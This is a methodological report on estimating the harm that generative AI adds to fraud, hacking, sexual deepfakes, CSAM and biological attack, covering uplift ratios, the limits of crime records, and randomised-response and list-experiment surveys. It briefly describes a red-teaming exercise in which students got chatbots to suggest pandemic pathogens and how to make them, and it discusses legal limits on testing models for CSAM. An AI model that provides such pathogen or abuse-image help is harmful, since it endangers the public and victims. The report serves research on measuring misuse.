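# Estimating how much generative AI adds to real-world crime and harm when the harm cannot ethically be caused

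## What has to be estimated, and why it cannot be measured directly

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Most of its use is ordinary work, but some people use it for crimes such as writing scam messages, imitating the voice of a victim's relative, looking for weaknesses in a company's network, or turning a photograph of a classmate into pornography. Governments and AI companies want to know how much harm this adds so they can decide which models to release, what to forbid and where to spend on defence. The added harm is hard to measure because, as criminologists know from studying other crimes, offenders hide what they do and researchers cannot ethically cause more crime in order to study it.

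Four cases recur in the research. Fraud is the most familiar. Criminologist Maras's *AI crime* describes calls in which a grandparent hears what seems to be a grandchild in distress, as well as fake websites and scripts for long investment scams. In computer intrusion, AI can help someone find a flaw in another person's system or write the malicious code to break in. Sexual images made without consent include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which some countries criminalize even when the child is invented, and "nudified" pictures of real adults. Biological attack, in which someone makes and releases a dangerous pathogen with AI's help, is, unlike the others, so rare that no annual count could show a trend.

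Maras says "we don't really know" how common AI crime is. No worldwide standard exists for recording it, so the evidence consists largely of court cases, press releases and news reports.

### The experiment nobody may run

The obvious experiment would recruit a thousand people who intend to commit fraud, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI system, and compare the two groups' victims' losses a year later. Because access to the AI would be random, a large enough difference in losses could be attributed to it.

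*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) explains why researchers cannot cause this harm in order to measure it. To learn how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian-backed propaganda operation, would use a new model, a researcher would have to give it to the agency. The paper also rules out releasing an AI-designed pathogen to see whether it works. Ethics boards require researchers to keep harm to participants low, and the victims of a real fraud have not agreed to take part in a study.

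Researchers can imitate some kinds of misuse fairly closely. Goldstein and Sastry describe a study in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and counted the replies. Legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often, and the harm was limited to some wasted staff time. A company can also add AI-written messages to the phishing drills (fake scam emails) it already runs on its employees. In biology, researchers give novices a proxy task, which is harmless laboratory work chosen because it needs some of the same skills as misuse.

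Producing synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is itself a crime, whereas a fake phishing email in a staff drill defrauds nobody. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that making, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK, including AI-generated ones. The Act adds an offence of making or possessing an image generator built to make them, punishable by up to five years in prison, though that offence was not in force when the Act became law. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, examined the law of England and Wales and of the United States and found no widely operational, lawful way for researchers to test whether a system can produce CSAM. The UK Act contains a defence for organisations that the government authorises to run such tests, but officials were still setting it up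 in November 2026. The United States has no equivalent.

Researchers therefore use substitutes that are far removed from the real harm. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) used "child wearing glasses" as its stand-in. It is unclear whether results about glasses carry over to abuse material. Mai and colleagues note that a model may represent the forbidden content differently, and that offenders may customise models in ways the stand-in does not copy. The law allows more testing with images of adults, because consenting adults can take the place of victims. Such tests can show how quickly a tool works and how real the pictures look, but they cannot measure the injury, which comes from the lack of consent.

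A working legal defence would let an authorised laboratory find out what a model can produce, but not how many more people make abuse images because the model exists.

### Harm with AI, minus harm without it

That last quantity depends on a comparison with what the same offenders would have done in the same year without the AI system. Nobody can observe this alternative, which researchers call the counterfactual. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses it to define "marginal risk", the risk that openly downloadable models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines "harmful capability uplift" as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

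"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) for what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI for changes between one model version and the next. In this report, *misuse uplift* means the harm, or the ability to do harm, that exists because offenders have generative AI, compared with what they would have done using other tools. Its two parts are *capability uplift*, which concerns what a person can do, as measured on a task, and *harm uplift*, which concerns how much harm occurs in the world.

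The choice of counterfactual can completely change the estimate. Suppose ten similar models are already in circulation and a company releases an eleventh. The new model adds almost nothing compared with a world that already has the other ten, but all eleven together may add a great deal compared with a world without generative AI. People who disagree about the effect of AI on crime are sometimes using different baselines. The baseline also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so a comparison group with "only the internet" may be getting AI help anyway.

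Harm itself breaks down into three factors:

**harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

or *H = A × p × D*. If the subscript 1 marks the world with AI and 0 the world without it, harm uplift is

***A*₁*p*₁*D*₁ − *A*₀*p*₀*D*₀**

If *p* is the share of all attempts that succeed and *D* is the average damage per successful attempt, then the number of attempts multiplied by *p* and *D* equals total harm by definition. The calculation goes wrong when these terms describe different populations, for instance when the success rate comes from student volunteers and the number of attempts comes from police files on professional gangs.

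AI can affect each factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits attempts further into the number of attackers and the attacks each one launches per year. It calls an increase in attacks "volume uplift", a better chance that an attack works "efficacy uplift", and the ability to go after larger, richer or better defended victims "target uplift". In fraud, one tool might do all three by holding fifty conversations at once, imitating a trusted voice and picking out wealthy victims. With sexual images, AI may mostly change who is targeted. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the message board 4chan in which non-celebrities made up 55.8% of nudification targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

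The figures in this table are invented, for one year of one kind of fraud.

| Situation | Attempts using AI | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 10,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI writes every message, nothing else changes | 100% | 10,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI raises each factor by a fifth | 100% | 12,000 | 1.2% | $2,400 | $345,600 |
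| AI doubles attempts, wary victims halve success | 100% | 20,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI adds 100 attempts on rich victims, of which 20 succeed at $50,000 each | 1% | 10,100 | 1.19% | $10,000 | $1,200,000 |

The *prevalence of AI use*, meaning the share of offences or offenders that involve AI whether or not it changed anything, is by itself a very poor guide to harm. If AI writes every message and nothing else changes, AI is part of every offence but harm uplift is zero. In the case where AI adds a hundred attempts on rich victims, it is involved in only one offence in a hundred, yet total loss rises sixfold. Measuring a single factor can also mislead. In the case where wary victims cancel out the increase in attempts, a researcher who counted only attempts would conclude that fraud had doubled.

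Early AI-written phishing may have been close to the zero-uplift case. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. They also note that an industry group's count of attacks fell sharply after Freenom, a provider of free web addresses, shut down its free service. If losing free addresses reduced attacks but access to AI writing did not increase them, writing was probably not what held phishers back. They concede that slow adoption of AI would also fit these figures. The figures also cover only the models of 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

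AI's effect on what people can do can also differ from its effect on the harm they cause. A novice may learn from a chatbot how to break into a network and never try it. A skilled fraudster may write no better with AI but use it to reach ten times as many people, which a test of writing quality would not measure.

### The uplift ratio

To put a number on capability uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing:

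**U = (performance of a person with AI) / (performance of a person without AI)**

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and 5 means it multiplied performance by five. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in one trial and 4.16 for the accuracy of novices on computer-based biology tasks in another.

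If nobody succeeds without AI, the denominator is zero and U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has turned someone incapable into a threat. This is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't show how much AI helps, because the ratio is infinite whether the success rate with AI is 1% or 90%. The absolute difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, is one percentage point in the first case and 90 in the second. The harm equation also needs this difference rather than the ratio. If attempts and damage stay the same, the added harm is *A* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*.

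The ratio of assisted to unaided success rates can mislead even when the unaided rate is above zero. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but over a thousand attempts the first adds four successes and the second adds four hundred. If none of 20 unaided volunteers succeeds, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), so an "infinite" uplift may be due only to the small sample.

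Vaccaro and colleagues also see it as an advantage that U has no units, because they think this lets readers compare very different tasks. That works for success rates and counts, but badly for marks on a scoring sheet. A rise from 20 to 50 marks gives U = 2.5, but if the examiners give everyone 20 extra marks for the easy opening steps, the same performances score 40 and 70 and U falls to 1.75. If a study publishes its raw results both with and without AI, readers can compute both the ratio and the difference.

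Even a perfect U for success rates would measure only the middle term of the harm equation, *p*₁/*p*₀, and would not show whether more people try.

### What the records miss, and what a study can get wrong

The other route is to count the crimes that have happened, but official statistics are incomplete. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) uses the criminologists' term "dark figure" for occurrences that count as crime by some criterion but appear in no official statistics. Victims may not notice a fraud, or may be too ashamed to report it, and police do not record everything they are told.

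According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics*, the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet handled this problem by assuming a nearly invariable relationship between the offences that courts dealt with and the unknown total. Haverkamp (2020), a history of research on the dark figure, calls this the "constant ratio law". If courts always deal with one crime in ten, a doubling in their records means that total crime has doubled.

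AI gives several reasons to doubt that the ratio of recorded to actual crime stays constant. If fraud doubles while better imitations halve the share of victims who notice, recorded fraud stays flat. Records can also overstate growth when investigators start looking harder. According to the UK government factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that searches for child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385% on the year before, which implies 13 videos in 2024. Real growth was surely large, since video generators improved a great deal in between, but the increase combines growth in the number of videos with changes in detection, and the two counts alone cannot separate them. Records can also include a crime without showing that AI was used, since people who share AI-made images rarely disclose how they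 made them, as Mai and colleagues observe.

Methodologists group the ways a study can mislead under the heading of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts the standard list to AI. A study might, for example, ask volunteers to write scam emails, give half of them a chatbot, and have raters score how convincing the emails are.

*Internal validity* asks whether the chatbot caused the difference in scores. It fails if the comparison group went home and used a chatbot there.

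A score has *construct validity* if it measures what the study claims to measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their emails easy to see through, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a study that gives higher scores to more convincing emails measures the wrong skill.

*External validity* asks whether the finding holds for other people, tasks, models and settings, such as a professional gang using next year's model. (The guidelines also list statistical conclusion validity, which covers errors like reading too much into 20 volunteers.)

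Because researchers may not cause harm, meeting some of these demands makes it harder to meet others. Researchers can randomly assign AI use only if they replace the crime with something harmless, which weakens construct and external validity. Data on real crimes cover actual offenders and losses, but those offenders chose whether to use AI, and the ones who did may differ from the rest in skill, money or ambition.

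### Three stages of evidence

Goldstein and Sastry's framework arranges the evidence on misuse in three stages. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published a short guide to it.

*Plausibility* is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all. Testers act as attackers and try to make it happen once. A success shows that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tools. Goldstein and Sastry discuss a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise caught policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the students could have found as much with Google.

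*Performance* covers how well and how reliably the system does the job, at what cost, and compared with which other tools. This category includes benchmarks, controlled experiments and capability uplift.

*Observed use* measures whether people actually use generative AI for crime or other harm. The evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their accounts, from journalists and investigators, and from incident databases. This evidence can correct bad guesses. In the 1980s, US officials worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. But the sample is skewed because investigators see the offenders who failed to hide.

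The stages supply only some terms of the harm equation. Performance tests can estimate *p*₁ and *p*₀. Observed use gives at best the prevalence of AI use among detected offenders. *D* is missing because, as CSET states, the framework addresses the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research. No stage yields *A*₀, the number of attempts there would have been without AI. For example, a company that closes a hundred accounts for using its model in romance fraud still doesn't know how many of those fraudsters would have been defrauding people anyway.

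## Asking people whether they have offended

Offenders usually know what they have done even when victims and police do not. Criminologists therefore run self-report offending surveys, which ask a sample of people, often pupils or householders, which offences they have committed, how often and over what period. The questions can be blunt. Cobo, Castillo and colleagues (2021), in *Indirect questioning methods for sensitive survey questions*, asked inmates of a Spanish prison "Have you ever stolen?" and "Have you ever committed arson?" Another reason to ask offenders about AI misuse is that they may be the only people who know whether an AI system played a part.

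Questions that begin "Have you ever" measure the share of people who have done something at least once in their lives. Harm uplift depends on attempts per year, but a lifetime question puts someone who stole one bicycle in 1998 in the same category as someone who steals one every week.

Researchers check such surveys by questioning people whose history they already know from other sources, and many of these people deny it. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) cites a review in which 30 to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-reported their drug use. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a survey that asked university alumni about poor grades and compared their answers with the university's records. False denials were most common in telephone interviews, but many alumni also denied their poor grades online. Few researchers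 have checked the special techniques described below in this way. A review of 35 years of work on one family of these techniques found six published studies that compared individual answers with the truth, on matters such as arrests and welfare fraud, and Höglinger and Jann knew of five more.

A record check can identify a convicted thief who denies the conviction, but even a good one can't show whether people admit the thefts that police never heard about, which are the main reason for doing the survey.

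A household survey misses prisoners and homeless people, and a national survey misses anyone who defrauds the country's citizens from abroad. Serious offenders are also rare. If one adult in 100,000 belonged to an organised fraud gang, a survey of 7,000 adults would most likely contain none of them.

### Three ways to hide the answer

Statisticians have found ways to give survey respondents less reason to lie. They scramble each answer so that it reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it, then estimate the share of offenders in the whole group. These methods can't make up for the people who don't respond.

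Stanley Warner proposed the first such method, *randomised response*, in 1965. The researcher writes two opposite statements, such as "I have made a sexual deepfake" (a fake sexual image of a real person) and "I have never made a sexual deepfake". Each respondent privately draws a card with one of the statements on it and says only "true" or "false". Anyone who hears the answer does not know which statement it refers to.

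Let *p* be the chance of drawing the sensitive statement, π the true share of offenders, and λ the share of people who say "true". Offenders say "true" to the first statement and everyone else says it to the second, so

**λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)**

The researcher knows *p* and observes λ, and can solve for the unknown:

**π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)**

If *p* is 1, this is an ordinary direct question. If *p* is one half, the denominator is zero and the answers provide no information. Later variants change the cards. In the *forced-response* version, some cards instruct the respondent to say "yes", some to say "no", and the rest to tell the truth. In the *unrelated-question* version, some cards lead to a harmless question, such as one about a birthday.

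The *crosswise model* needs no cards. Respondents see two statements, one sensitive and one harmless, and report only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020), in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*, used "I was born in November or December" as the harmless statement, which is true of 15.8% of Germans. Warner's formula still applies, but λ is now the share who answer "same" and *p* is the share of people with the harmless trait. A guilty person has no obviously safer answer, because neither "same" nor "different" admits guilt.

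In a *list experiment*, the researcher randomly splits the sample in two. One half sees a list of harmless items and the other half sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Everybody reports how many items apply to them, without saying which. The estimate is simply a difference between averages:

**π = (average count with the sensitive item) − (average count without it)**

Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. People shown a list of four ordinary campaign experiences, such as posters going up nearby, reported having had 1.73 of them on average. People whose list also included voting for a politician because of a gift of money reported 1.96, which implies that about 23% had voted for that reason. A third group, whose extra item was receiving money, reported 1.93, which implies that 20% had received it. The true share of people swayed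 by money can't be larger than the share who received it, so the gap is a sign of how noisy these estimates are.

### What the privacy costs

Suppose 2% of 2,000 respondents have committed the offence, and everyone follows the instructions and tells the truth. The estimate from an ordinary direct question then has a standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling) of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000), or about 0.3 percentage points.

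Under Warner's method with *p* = 0.75, the 40 offenders produce about 30 "true" answers. The 1,960 others produce about 490, because a quarter of them draw "I have never". That makes 520 in all. Had nobody offended, the researcher would have expected 500. The whole evidence for the offence is thus 20 extra answers in 2,000, and the number of "true" answers varies by about 20 through luck alone. The formula for the standard error gives

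**√(λ(1 − λ) / *n*) / (2*p* − 1) = √(0.26 × 0.74 / 2,000) / 0.5 ≈ 0.020**

or 2 percentage points. A researcher who asked nobody anything and simply wrote down "zero" would also be wrong by 2 points.

The other methods differ in how much noise they add. The table keeps the same 2,000 people and 2% prevalence.

| Question | Standard error (percentage points) | Sample needed to match the direct question |
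|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.3 | 2,000 |
| Crosswise, with a November or December birthday | 1.2 | 31,000 |
| Forced response, with 20% "yes" cards and 20% "no" cards | 1.5 | 47,000 |
| Warner, with a 75% chance of the sensitive statement | 2.0 | 79,000 |
| List experiment, with typical harmless items | 3.9 | about 310,000 |

The list experiment is the least precise method because only half the sample sees the sensitive item, and those people report only a total that also counts the harmless items. Blair and colleagues calculate that at 50% prevalence its estimate is about 14 times as variable as one from a direct question. At 2% the ratio is over 150, because a direct question is very precise when almost everyone says no, but the harmless items add as much noise as before.

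Researchers can recover some of this precision with a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive item appears on only one of them. Lépine, Treibich and D'Exelle (2020), in *Nothing but the truth*, used this method to ask sex workers in Senegal about condoms and women in Burkina Faso about violence from a partner. Respondents counted by moving marbles from one hand to the other behind their backs. The second list cut standard errors by about 40%. The same cut would lower the standard error of the list experiment in the table to about 2.3 points, which is still more than the 2% it is meant to measure.

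A list experiment keeps each person's answer private, but this is worthwhile only if a direct question would have been badly wrong, and denial can cause only a small error when the behaviour is rare. If 2% of people have offended and all of them deny it, the direct estimate is too low by 2 percentage points. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, the authors' corrections to their own paper, shows that a list experiment with 2,000 people is more accurate only when the direct question is off by more than 3.9 points. A list experiment of that size therefore can't improve on a direct question about an offence that 2% of people have committed, even if all of them deny it.

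### When innocent people say yes

We have assumed so far that respondents follow the instructions, but some misread questions, click at random to finish sooner, or confess to something as a joke. These errors have little effect on estimates of common behaviour, but when the behaviour is rare they can account for almost all of the confessions.

Suppose one person in a thousand has committed an offence, and 2% of innocent people wrongly say yes when asked (the false positive rate). Among 10,000 respondents there are 10 offenders and 9,990 others. If all the offenders confess, the researcher gets 10 true admissions and about 200 false ones. About 95% of the "yes" answers are then false, and the estimated prevalence is 2.1% when the true figure is 0.1%.

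A larger sample does not help, because the number of false answers grows with it. A researcher who knew the false positive rate exactly could subtract it, but if the rate is known only to be between 1.5 and 2.5%, the uncertainty is ten times as large as the quantity being measured.

Random ticking especially distorts the results of the scrambled questions because it pulls their estimates towards 50%. If everyone in a group chose "same" or "different" by tossing a coin, about half would say "same", and the crosswise formula would give a prevalence of about 50%, whatever birthday the researcher used. If four in every hundred respondents tick at random, the estimate for a rare offence therefore rises by about two percentage points. Warner's formula behaves in the same way.

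### Tests against known behaviour

For decades researchers mostly judged these methods by whether they produced more admissions than a direct question. They assumed that offenders under-report, so a higher figure must be more accurate. But false positives also raise the figure, and researchers need to know who is guilty to distinguish them from true admissions.

Höglinger and Jann arranged this with a dice game in which cheating was a harmless stand-in for an offence. They recruited 6,505 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 6,152 of them. Players could win two dollars by lying about a roll of an on-screen die. In one version, they had to predict the roll in their heads, so the researchers could work out how many had cheated (an honest player wins one time in six) but not who. In the other, players won by rolling a six, and the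 computer recorded the roll, so the researchers could identify each cheat. The researchers then asked players whether they had reported honestly, randomly assigning each person to a direct question or one of three scrambled ones.

About a quarter of players cheated in the private version. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and the forced-response and unrelated-question methods did not significantly improve on that. The crosswise model detected 28% of the cheaters and estimated an overall cheating rate of about 15%, much closer to the true rate than the direct question's estimate of under 5%. By the old standard, it was the best method, but it also classed 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Because honest players outnumbered cheaters three to one, they made up a little over half of the 15%.

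In the recorded version, only about 5% cheated, and direct questioning estimated that rate accurately. The crosswise model overstated it by about 8 percentage points, with a false positive rate of 11.9%. The forced-response method gave a slightly negative estimate, which can happen when people who draw a "yes" card refuse to give that answer.

Cobo and colleagues tested forced response on real offenders and judged it much more favourably. They randomly assigned 792 male inmates in Granada either to answer direct questions or to use a deck of cards that made a fifth of them say "yes" and a fifth say "no".

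| Ever done | Direct question | Forced response |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 58% | 83% |
| Illegal drugs | 70% | 99.8% |
| Violence against property | 30% | 59% |
| Dangerous speeding | 72% | 94% |
| Arson | 7.5% | 27% |

The researchers attribute the gaps to inmates hiding their past from the interviewer. That is plausible, and random answering can't fully explain them, because it would have pulled the figures for theft and drugs down towards 50%. But other mistakes would push the figures up. If inmates had ignored the "no" cards and answered truthfully, a true theft rate of 58% would have come out as 77%. The higher figure is therefore more accurate only if the men followed the cards. For a stronger check, the researchers could have counted how many convicted thieves denied ever stealing under each method, since the interviewers recorded each man's conviction and 335 of the 792 were serving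 time for theft.

To estimate how much people hide, Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments from three decades in which researchers had expected respondents to misreport, and compared each with a direct question. In the 196 where researchers expected under-reporting, the direct question gave a figure 3.5 points lower on average, after correction. For vote buying the gap was 8.4 points. Results varied so much that the next study could plausibly find anything from 26 points of under-reporting to 19 points of over-reporting. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. These comparisons assume that people answer more honestly in list experiments, but can't test that assumption. If people also lie in list experiments, they hide more than the gap shows.

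There is some evidence that people consider editing their answers to questions that use lists. *Can you repeat the question* (Bell and Bishai, 2021) reports how long 6,035 women in Rajasthan took to answer a list that included abortion and another that did not. Compared with other women, those who elsewhere admitted an abortion took about five seconds longer on the list that included it. Bell and Bishai had predicted such a delay if women were deciding whether to edit their answer. However, the effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and these women also had one more event to count, which could explain some of the delay.

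Defenders of the crosswise model reply that respondents did not understand it. Meisters and colleagues tested this on 2,713 Germans. They set three word puzzles, the last almost impossible, and offered a prize draw to people who claimed to have solved all three. Between 57 and 59% made that claim, and they were almost certainly lying. The researchers then asked respondents whether they had exaggerated. Some got a direct question, some got a crosswise question with brief instructions, and some got a crosswise question with a full explanation and six comprehension questions, with up to three attempts at each.

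| | Direct | Crosswise, brief | Crosswise, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of cheats | 12% | 31% | 25% |
| Cheats missed | 82% | 57% | 66% |
| Honest people classed as cheats | 2.5% | 14.3% | 13.1% |
| Median time | 9 seconds | 43 seconds | 380 seconds |

Across all participants, the longer instructions barely reduced false positives, and more cheats went undetected. The instructions worked best among people with at least 12 years of schooling who eventually passed every check, whose false positive rate fell to zero. Among less educated people who passed the same checks, the rate was 25%. Of the people given the longer instructions, 19% gave up before the end, compared with 3% of those given the brief ones.

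The defence therefore holds only partly, and only for well-educated people with time to spare. The estimate of zero has a standard error of 4.35 points, so it is also consistent with a true false positive rate of several percent. An error of that size is tolerable when half the sample has cheated on a puzzle, but not when one person in a thousand has committed the crime being studied. Direct questions can produce false positives too. Meisters and colleagues stress that 2.5% of honest people confessed to cheating when asked outright, although Höglinger and Jann found no clear sign of this with their own direct question.

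### Surveys of people who make sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the form of AI misuse that best suits a survey, because ordinary people make them with cheap apps. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports on a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whom a market research company recruited from its online panels. The researchers asked directly whether people had made, shared or threatened to share fake sexual images of another adult without permission. In all, 3.2% said they had done at least one of these things with AI. The rate was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in America. (A plain average of the three would be 4.1%, so the headline figure evidently gives America more weight for its larger population.)

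If the deepfake survey had errors like those in the German puzzle study, the true figure could be well below or above 3.2%. If 2.5% of innocent respondents confessed and every offender did too, it would be about 0.7%. If no innocent respondent confessed and half the offenders kept quiet, it would be 6.4%, about nine times as high. These are only illustrations, because neither error rate comes from the deepfake survey, but the 3.2% alone can't rule out either figure.

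Men and younger adults admitted more, which matches other studies of image abuse and would not result from purely random clicking. Among people who admitted sharing such images, more said the images showed men (56%) than women (41%), whereas Döring and Le (2026), in an overview of the research, report that the victims in studies of social media posts are predominantly women. Young men may be passing round fakes of each other as jokes, which their friends don't post about online, or some people may have been joking when they said they had shared such images.

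Researchers could reduce the share of confessions that are false by sampling groups in which the behaviour is more common. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026), in *AI Altered Explicit Imagery Abuse*, questioned 1,210 people in Spain aged 16 to 29. If young people offend more often than older people but give false confessions no more often, a larger share of the confessions in such a sample will be true.

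Some widely quotable numbers do not measure the rate of offending. Fowler, in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*, describes a survey of 1,314 American teenagers by the Youth AI Safety Institute, in which nearly one in five said they had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had. If one teenager in a hundred made such content and twenty schoolmates knew about each of those teenagers, about a fifth of teenagers could truthfully give that answer. The survey does show how far the practice has entered teenage life.

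A scrambled question, such as the crosswise model, could have made the Umbach survey less accurate. With 7,231 people, the standard error would have been an acceptable 0.7 percentage points or so. But a false positive rate of 11%, like the one Höglinger and Jann found, would have turned a true rate of 3.2% into an estimate of nearly 14%.

Indirect questions are better suited to misconduct that many people commit, such as students' undeclared use of AI for coursework. A close precedent is *Physical and cognitive doping in university students using the unrelated question model* (Dietz, Quermann and colleagues, 2018). Its questionnaire, handed out in lectures at the University of Mainz, got 1,206 responses. A birthday determined whether each student answered a harmless question or one about taking substances to improve mental performance in the past year. When two thirds of students got the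 sensitive question, an estimated 18% had taken such substances (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 23.5%). When only a third got it, the estimate was 22.5% and the interval was wider, from 11 to 34%.

Their definition of "brain doping" put caffeine tablets in the same category as cocaine. A survey of undeclared AI use could easily make the same mistake by counting students who had a chatbot correct their commas in the same category as students who had it write the essay.

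### An admission of AI use is not a measure of uplift

Even if every answer in the deepfake survey was true, the 3.2% would show only the share of adults who had used AI for this abuse, not how many of them would have behaved differently without AI.

Another 1.4% of the survey's respondents said they had made, shared or threatened to share altered sexual images without AI, and 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved. Conventional editing was therefore a real alternative, and some of the people who used AI would presumably have turned to editing without AI. If AI discourages nobody from offending, it turned between zero and 3.2% of adults into offenders. This range assumes that all offenders admitted what they had done. If half of them did not, the upper limit doubles.

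Counting offenders also leaves out how much each one does. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, a press release from the NPCC in Britain, mentions one creator who had posted over 1,800 videos. A survey would count him as one offender, the same as someone who made a single picture and deleted it. If AI enabled him to make 1,800 videos instead of 20, most of the added harm would come from the extra videos, and a yes-or-no question would miss it.

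Researchers could ask people who admit making a deepfake what they would have done without AI, offering a list of alternatives: nothing, editing a photo by hand, paying someone else, or spreading a real picture. The answers would show which alternatives offenders knew about and thought they could use. They might also distinguish people who set out to hurt someone from people who were playing with a new app. Umbach and colleagues found that creators most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, while 22% wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Many of the experimenters would plausibly have done nothing without the app, whereas someone determined to ruin a former partner's reputation had other ways to do it.

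But these answers are guesses about what would have happened without AI, and respondents have reasons to distort them. An offender who says "the app made it so easy" is offering an excuse as well as an explanation. A skilled fraudster may instead insist that he never needed a chatbot. Offenders also can't report effects that they don't see. A fraudster may know that he now sends more messages, but not whether his victims would otherwise have lost their money to another fraudster. And the survey doesn't reach anyone who would have offended without AI but did not.

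Questions about the past require less imagination than hypothetical ones. Researchers can ask people when they first offended, what tools they used, how long one image took, and how many they made in a month. Someone who altered photographs by hand in 2019 and switched to an app in 2024 can describe both periods, and the difference is at least a rough estimate of what the app added for that person. People who started only after the apps appeared have no earlier period to describe, and they are the ones AI is most likely to have drawn in. In long interviews, a researcher can ask them what they had considered before and what stopped them. Flynn et al. (2025), in *Sexualized deepfake abuse*, gathered perpetrators' own accounts of their motives, and such questions would fit naturally in a study of that kind.

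False confessions would also make the follow-up answers unreliable. A rate of 3.2% among 7,231 people is about 230 admissions. If 2% of innocent respondents had confessed, about 140 of the 230 would be describing what they would have done as an alternative to an act they never committed.

### Which harms a survey can reach

It is worth asking large samples of young people the same direct questions every year about sexual images of adults and images that teenagers make of each other. If the false positive rate stays roughly constant, subtracting one year's result from the next largely removes its effect, so the trend is more trustworthy than the level. A rise could still come from better apps, changing attitudes or greater willingness to confess, so its cause would have to be established separately.

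It is much harder to survey adults about making sexual images of younger children they don't know. The offence is rarer, the penalties are severe, and an admission could oblige the researcher to go to the police. Umbach and colleagues asked only about images of people over 18.

Ordinary people might admit in a survey to using AI to fake a receipt or pad an insurance claim, and perhaps enough of them do it to be detectable despite false answers. Professional fraud gangs and skilled computer intruders will not turn up in a consumer panel. The method is useless for biological attacks, because any plausible number of real plotters would be too small to detect among the respondents who ticked the wrong box.

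The Granada study suggests that researchers could reach some professional criminals by questioning people already in prison for fraud or hacking. AI use may be common enough among them that a few false answers would barely distort the estimate, and researchers could check each prisoner's account against the case file. However, this sample would include only offenders who were caught. AI also changes from month to month, and someone convicted two years ago can describe only the tools they had before their arrest.

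## Counting victims and reports, and estimating what the counts miss

Victim surveys ask a random sample of adults or firms whether anyone defrauded, hacked or threatened them in the past year. They can pick up crimes by professional fraudsters, who do not join consumer panels, as well as crimes by gangs on another continent and crimes that nobody reported to the police. Researchers also use reports that victims and companies send to the police or a hotline, and incident databases compiled from news coverage. The conditions for a case to be recorded differ across these three sources.

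| Source | A case gets in if | Cases it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | a victim in the sample noticed the crime, remembers it and agrees to answer | unnoticed frauds; rare, very large losses |
| Police or complaints centre | the victim recognised a crime and thought it worth reporting | small or embarrassing losses |
| Hotline that companies report to | a company's software or staff spotted a file or an account | anything on services that don't look, or on an offender's own computer |
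| News-based incident database | a journalist wrote about it | ordinary cases |

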